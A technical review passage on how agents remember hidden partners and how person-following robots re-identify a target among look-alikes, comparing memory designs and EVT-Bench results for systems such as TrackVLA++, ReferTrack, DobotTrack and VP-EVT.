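The right agent had better information but used it badly. It knew about the third agent and knew that its partner, the left agent, was out of view when it met the third agent. But the memory rule predicts a remembered agent's actions from everything the remembering agent knows, so the right agent planned as though the left agent had also seen the obstacle and would switch to 2. It should have expected a mismatch and gone to its safe square, but to do so it needed to remember what its partner had seen as well as where its partner was. Interactive POMDPs represent this kind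 of nested belief.

Memory fails in a similar way in the example with an unknown agent. The middle of three agents remembers a partner on its right and leaves the better goal to that partner, without knowing that the unknown agent on its left is heading for the other goal. The agent without memory goes for the better goal, which happens to be the best move for the team.

### When to discount a remembered agent

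In the example with a random partner, the memory leads to a worse decision because it keeps only the most likely outcome and discards the uncertainty. The partner ends up with setting 2 with probability 0.51 and setting 3 with probability 0.49, so the other agent chooses 2. At the centre, an agent with setting 3 earns 2 points per step, and each agent earns a further 10 if their settings match. The team's expected reward per step is therefore 0.51 × 20 + 0.49 × 2 = 11.18, whereas choosing 3 would give 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 24 = 12.78.

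The agent without memory chooses 3 because it gives a higher reward when nobody else is around, so it makes the right choice without considering its partner. An agent that remembered both probabilities would also choose 3. The example therefore supports keeping the whole belief, since forgetting the partner gives the same result only by coincidence.

DeWeese and Qu suggest removing agents from memory when confidence in them is low. They used a similar rule in a simulation with 100 agents, where an agent cleared its memory once its remembered group reached four. Larger groups acted partly at random, which made the estimates unreliable. The agents had no collisions over 1,000 steps.

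But how much confidence is enough depends on the decision. Suppose a robot has arranged to lift a crate with a colleague who is now out of view. Let q be the probability that the plan still holds. Going to the meeting point earns G if the colleague comes and L if not, and doing something else earns F. The robot should go if qG + (1 − q)L is greater than F, or

$$q > \frac{F-L}{G-L}.$$

With G = 10, L = −5 and F = 1, the threshold is 40%. If the colleague has a 2% chance each minute of meeting somebody who changes the plan, q after t minutes is 0.98^t. It falls below 40% after 46 minutes, and the robot should then stop relying on the colleague's help.

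The robot should not delete the colleague from its memory, though. The colleague still has a 39% chance of being on the way to the crate, and a robot driving past an exit on that route should slow down if the chance of somebody stepping out is above 5%. A memory that is too uncertain for planning a joint task can still be good enough for avoiding a collision, so the robot needs to keep the probability and use a separate threshold for each decision.

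## What identifies an agent among look-alikes

In embodied visual tracking, a robot has to follow one person through a crowd and keep them in view with a camera that moves with it. The robot usually starts with a description, such as "the person in the red and yellow suit". It has to re-identify that person after every occlusion, and if it picks the wrong person, it follows a stranger.

Designers disagree about what information should be used to identify a target after it has been hidden. Some store the target's appearance, which stays useful for longer than its position but can be confused with a bystander's. Others predict the target's motion, which can separate two people in identical clothes, but only briefly, as the look-alike calculation in the warehouse showed. Others return to the description. It can't drift, because nothing rewrites it, but it matches everyone in the same uniform.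 Most systems combine at least two of these methods.

Many of them use the same simulated test, EVT-Bench. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) describes EVT-Bench as having 804 scenes, 100 human avatars and three test sets of 1,405 episodes each. The target is alone in the first set, appears among distractors in the second, and has an ambiguous description in the third. An episode succeeds if the robot ends it facing the target from one to three metres away.

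### Writing to memory only when confident

TrackVLA++, from October 2025, has an appearance memory that it updates selectively. *TrackVLA++* (2025) describes a language model with seven billion parameters that also reads images. Each step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the description, the last 32 frames and the target memory, which consists of four vectors.
2. It outputs one token for the target's direction and distance. The possible tokens divide a ring from 0.6 to 5 metres around the robot into 60 directions and 30 distances, which makes 1,800 cells. One further token means that the target is hidden or out of view.
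3. It uses that token to plan eight waypoints for the robot.
4. It takes the image features at the predicted position and mixes them into the memory for the next step.

The last step follows these equations:

$$M_t = (1-w)\,M_{t-1} + w\,f_{t-1}, \qquad w = \frac{C_{t-1}}{\bar C + C_{t-1}}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}$$

M is the memory, and f is the new features. C is the model's confidence, and C̄ is its average over all earlier steps. H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives its K position tokens, so C is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all are equally likely. If the model chooses the "hidden" token, C is set to 0 and the memory doesn't change.

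Without this gate, an occlusion could corrupt the memory. When a bystander steps in front of the target, the most likely position among those visible may be the bystander's, and the memory would take in the bystander's features as if they were the target's.

Suppose the robot is following A, with an average confidence of 0.9, when B walks in front and the robot picks B's position three times in a row. A pick with the usual confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or one half. A doubtful pick with C = 0.1 has a weight of 0.1. The table shows how much of the memory still comes from A.

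| Wrong picks so far | Every pick written at half weight | Doubtful picks, C = 0.1 | Target marked as hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 100% |

When A steps back into view, a tracker that picks whoever best matches the first memory will stay with B. It then writes B's features again, which reduces A's share of the memory to 6%, so each mistake makes the next one more likely. TrackVLA++ can also use the description and recent frames to recover, but the description doesn't help if B fits it too.

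The gate protects against a vague estimate of where the target is, but hardly at all against uncertainty about which of two people is the target. Suppose the model gives a probability of one half to each of two positions, one with A and one with B. With 1,801 tokens, C = 1 − log 2/log 1801, or about 0.91. The formula therefore assigns high confidence to an even split between two look-alikes, and the winner replaces about half of the memory.

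Long absences make this worse because hidden steps count as zeros in the average. After 100 visible steps at 0.9 and 100 hidden ones, the average is 0.45, so the first confident pick replaces two-thirds of the memory just when the robot is most likely to pick the wrong person.

With four cameras and distractors present, the full system succeeded in 74.0% of episodes. Removing the target memory lowered this to 71.2%, and removing the position token as well lowered it to 65.2%. The 2.8-point drop from removing the memory is hard to distinguish from noise, because when Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated one of their own trackers without changes on the same benchmark in *TRACE*, its success rate shifted by up to 2.7 points.

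### Choosing a person before choosing a path

*ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) turns identification into a multiple-choice question. It runs an ordinary person detector on each image and numbers the boxes. The model picks the box that fits the description, or "no exist" if none does, and only then plans a path.

The model by Ye and colleagues has an explicit target memory, a queue of the positions and sizes of the boxes it picked in recent frames. During training, they occasionally put a wrong box in the queue so that the model learns to cope with its own past mistakes. Unlike an error in an averaged memory, which only fades, a wrong box leaves the queue once enough new frames have arrived.

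ReferTrack succeeded in 73.3% of episodes with distractors. Success fell to 70.4% without the box queue, which stores earlier choices, and to 55.7% when the step that explicitly selects a person was also removed. Explicit selection therefore mattered far more than remembering earlier choices. When Ye and colleagues supplied the target's true boxes instead, success rose to 81.5%, close to the 85.1% of an expert controller that knows everyone's position. They conclude that identification is the main bottleneck.

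Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, report that their tracker failed mostly by losing the target early and never finding it again, and rarely by following the wrong person. The two findings may be compatible, since true boxes would prevent both kinds of failure.

*DobotTrack* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) stores appearance but uses most of its limited memory for the target. The model takes the current frame and seven earlier ones, and compresses each earlier frame from 256 vectors to 16. The compressor attends first to the region where the model had located the target in that frame, and then to the whole image. If the model had judged the target less than 50% likely to be visible, the compressor uses a learned "no target" vector in place of the region. If the model mislocates the target, the frame's summary can still be filled with a bystander's appearance, but that frame drops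 out of memory after 1.4 seconds.

Deng and colleagues compared compressors with and without this information about the target. Including it raised success from 55.3% to 67.6% with distractors and from 57.7% to 65.6% with ambiguous descriptions. The first gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since pooling each frame down to 16 vectors scored 61.3% with distractors. Compared with pooling, the gains are 6.3 points with distractors and 8.6 points with ambiguous descriptions. Among the three systems, this is the best evidence that what a memory keeps about its target affects whether the robot follows the right person.

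### Imitation, own rollouts and reward

TrackVLA++, ReferTrack and DobotTrack all learn by imitating an expert's recorded paths. They learn little about recovering from their own mistakes, because the expert rarely loses its target.

*VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) addresses this with DAgger. The policy drives the robot through training episodes while an expert with access to everyone's true position records the action it would have taken at each step. The policy then trains on these recorded actions, mixed with the original demonstrations. This is still imitation learning, since it uses no reward.

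Because the expert knows where the target is, it keeps chasing the person even when the camera can't see them. A policy trained on those commands learned to speed up without any visual evidence, which sharply increased collisions. Lee and colleagues therefore kept only three kinds of corrections: those with the target well framed, those with the robot too close, and those from the first two seconds after a loss, provided the policy had framed the target for at least a second beforehand. In the last case, the target still appears in the policy's 32-frame history.

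With distractors, this raised the success rate from 55.8% to 58.2% and lowered the collision rate from 12.1% to 10.1%. That is 34 more successful episodes out of 1,405. When Lee and colleagues evaluated the same model twice, about 23% of episodes changed outcome, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

Lyu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding their tracker for staying with the target and penalising collisions. They updated only the path planner and froze the recognition network, so the reward could only make the robot persist longer with its judgement of who the target was, not improve that judgement. With distractors, success rose from 41.4% to 44.0%, but collisions also rose, from 11.0% to 13.8%. A separate safety gate, which slows the robot when it estimates a high collision risk, then reduced collisions to 9.8%.

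### Scores on the shared benchmark

The table gives success rates in per cent and adds four systems. The system in *VLingNav* (2026) stores part of its past as text, and the one in *LightNav-0* (2026) is a general navigation model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (*CoMaTrack*, 2026) trained CoMaTrack against adaptive opponents, and Gong, Ying and colleagues (*TrackWAM*, 2026) trained TrackWAM to predict the target's next position. TRACE's scores with distractors and with ambiguous descriptions include its safety gate. Its score with the target alone comes from an extra round of reinforcement learning without the gate.

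| System | Training | Target alone | Distractors | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA++, one camera | Imitation | 86.0 | 66.5 | 51.2 |
| TrackVLA++, four cameras | Imitation | 90.9 | 74.0 | 55.9 |
| ReferTrack | Imitation | 89.4 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| VLX-Go | Imitation, including own rollouts | – | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| DobotTrack | Imitation | 90.2 | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| TrackWAM | Imitation | 92.2 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
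| VLingNav | Includes reinforcement learning | 88.4 | 67.6 | – |
| LightNav-0 | Includes reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 82.6 | – |
| CoMaTrack, several cameras | Includes reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 74.2 | 57.5 |
| TRACE | Includes reinforcement learning | 87.5 | 46.0 | 64.4 |

Most of these systems can follow a person who is alone, but their scores differ much more when other people are present. Training method doesn't explain the ranking, since both kinds produced high and low scores with distractors. ReferTrack's lead over TrackVLA++ on ambiguous descriptions, 74.1% to 51.2% with one camera each, is too large to be evaluation noise. It fits the idea that choosing among detected people helps, although the two systems also differ in their language models and training data.

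Smaller differences in score are less informative because the public test program has faults. Lee and colleagues found that it sets up the avatars and the target's identity only for the first episode of each run, so later episodes can show the wrong people or track the wrong target. Both they and Lyu and colleagues corrected such faults before testing, and the latter report that their correction moved scores by several points. TrackWAM also starts with a box around the target in the first image, which may make ambiguous descriptions less of a problem.

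### Predicting where the hidden person walks

The main evidence for predicted motion comes from *VP-EVT* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They built episodes in which a pedestrian gets between the robot and its target and stays there. A tracker that succeeded in 90% of ordinary episodes succeeded in 1% of these.

Wen and colleagues' system estimates the position and velocity of both the target and the pedestrian, with a measure of uncertainty. While the target is hidden, the system moves the target's estimated position forward at the last known velocity, corrects for the robot's own motion and increases the uncertainty. If it predicts that the pedestrian will keep blocking the view, it steers the robot around them. It succeeded in 77.5% of the difficult episodes, and in 47.5% without the updates during occlusion.

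Some of that 30-point drop comes from collisions rather than from losing track of the target. Collisions count as failures, and they occurred in 45.5% of episodes without the updating, compared with 9.5% with it. The system also avoids much of the identity problem by keeping hidden intervals short. Its longest loss of the target averaged 3.4 seconds per episode, compared with 19.9 seconds for the tracker it was built on. Predicted motion helps a robot get its target back into view, but this experiment doesn't show that a robot can use it to tell two look-alikes apart.

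TrackWAM's success rate fell from 92.2% to 66.1% when Gong and colleagues gave it only the current frame, and to 85.8% when they removed its prediction of the next frame's features. These results show that history and prediction help TrackWAM follow a target. But the target was alone in both tests, so they, too, leave open whether history or prediction helps identify it among look-alikes.

### Comparing people with everyone in view

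How useful a feature is for identifying someone depends on who else is in view. An orange vest, for example, identifies a worker only if nobody else is wearing one. Standard re-identification doesn't account for this because it scores each pair of images separately. Two workers in matching vests get a high similarity score mostly because of the vests, and the small differences that could separate them barely affect the score.

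Qin, Cao and Yao (2026), in *VLA-ReID*, tackled this with videos of bees, which look nearly identical and constantly hide one another. They made two changes. During training, each remembered bee has to be matched against every bee in the current frame, as it would be in actual tracking. The system also estimates what all the bees in the frame have in common and subtracts it. If b is a vector of length 1 that points in the shared direction, a feature vector x becomes

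$$\hat x = \frac{x - (x\cdot b)\,b}{\lVert x - (x\cdot b)\,b\rVert}.$$

In the full method, a learned gate decides how much to subtract in each dimension.

Suppose the first of two numbers represents the uniform and the second represents build. The robot has stored A as (0.98, 0.20) and B as (0.98, −0.20), and a new sighting of A gives (0.995, 0.10). Its similarity is 0.995 to A and 0.955 to B, a narrow lead that a small error elsewhere could reverse. Subtracting the shared first number changes the similarities to 1 and −1, but it also magnifies noise. If a shadow had changed the sighting's second number to −0.01, the result would have favoured B just as strongly.

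On the bee videos, the two changes cut identity switches from 606 to 437. Most of that drop came from training against whole frames, which alone cut switches to 466 but also lowered IDF1, a score for keeping identities correct over a whole video, from 64.1 to 63.1. Adding the subtraction raised IDF1 to 64.9. The correct bee ranked first in 88.2% of comparisons, up from 86.6%. The gains are modest, but they come from how the system compares appearances, since the detector and the motion model stayed the same.

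The method would need a change to work at the warehouse shelf. If only one person steps out, the robot has no crowd from which to estimate a shared appearance. A simple version that averages everyone in view would treat that person's whole appearance as shared and subtract it. The robot could instead estimate what A's and B's stored records have in common. Qin and colleagues also left absent and newly arrived bees out of their training objective, and their tracker only considers matches close to where it expects each bee to be. Their results therefore concern bees that stay close by, and provide little evidence about how well the method would identify an individual that returns somewhere else after a long absence.

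### Long absences, new clothes and evasion

Most of these memories are short. DobotTrack's oldest frame is 1.4 seconds old, and VLX-Go's 32 frames cover about three seconds. If a colleague spends a minute behind the shelf, both systems have only the description left to identify them by. TrackVLA++ can keep an appearance for that long, but its first memory update afterwards carries extra weight. EVT-Bench's overall scores can't be used to judge how much this matters because they don't measure how long a robot loses its target, as Wen and colleagues point out.

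Neither appearance nor description would reliably identify an agent that changes clothes out of view. If A puts on a jacket behind the shelf and B still matches A's old look, a tracker that relies on appearance could confidently choose B. Freezing the memory protects it from bystanders but also preserves the old look. Gong and colleagues' benchmark could test this because it can vary an avatar's hat, top, trousers and shoes separately. They used this feature to control how closely bystanders resemble the target, but it could also change the target's clothes while the target is hidden.

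A target who wants to get away can also exploit the robot's predictions, for example by turning back as soon as a shelf blocks the view. CoMaTrack begins to address this by training against adaptive opponents, and Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of such contests. Lyu and colleagues warn that a more persistent tracker is also better at following people who don't want to be followed. They haven't checked whether the tracker's identity errors affect some groups of people more than others.
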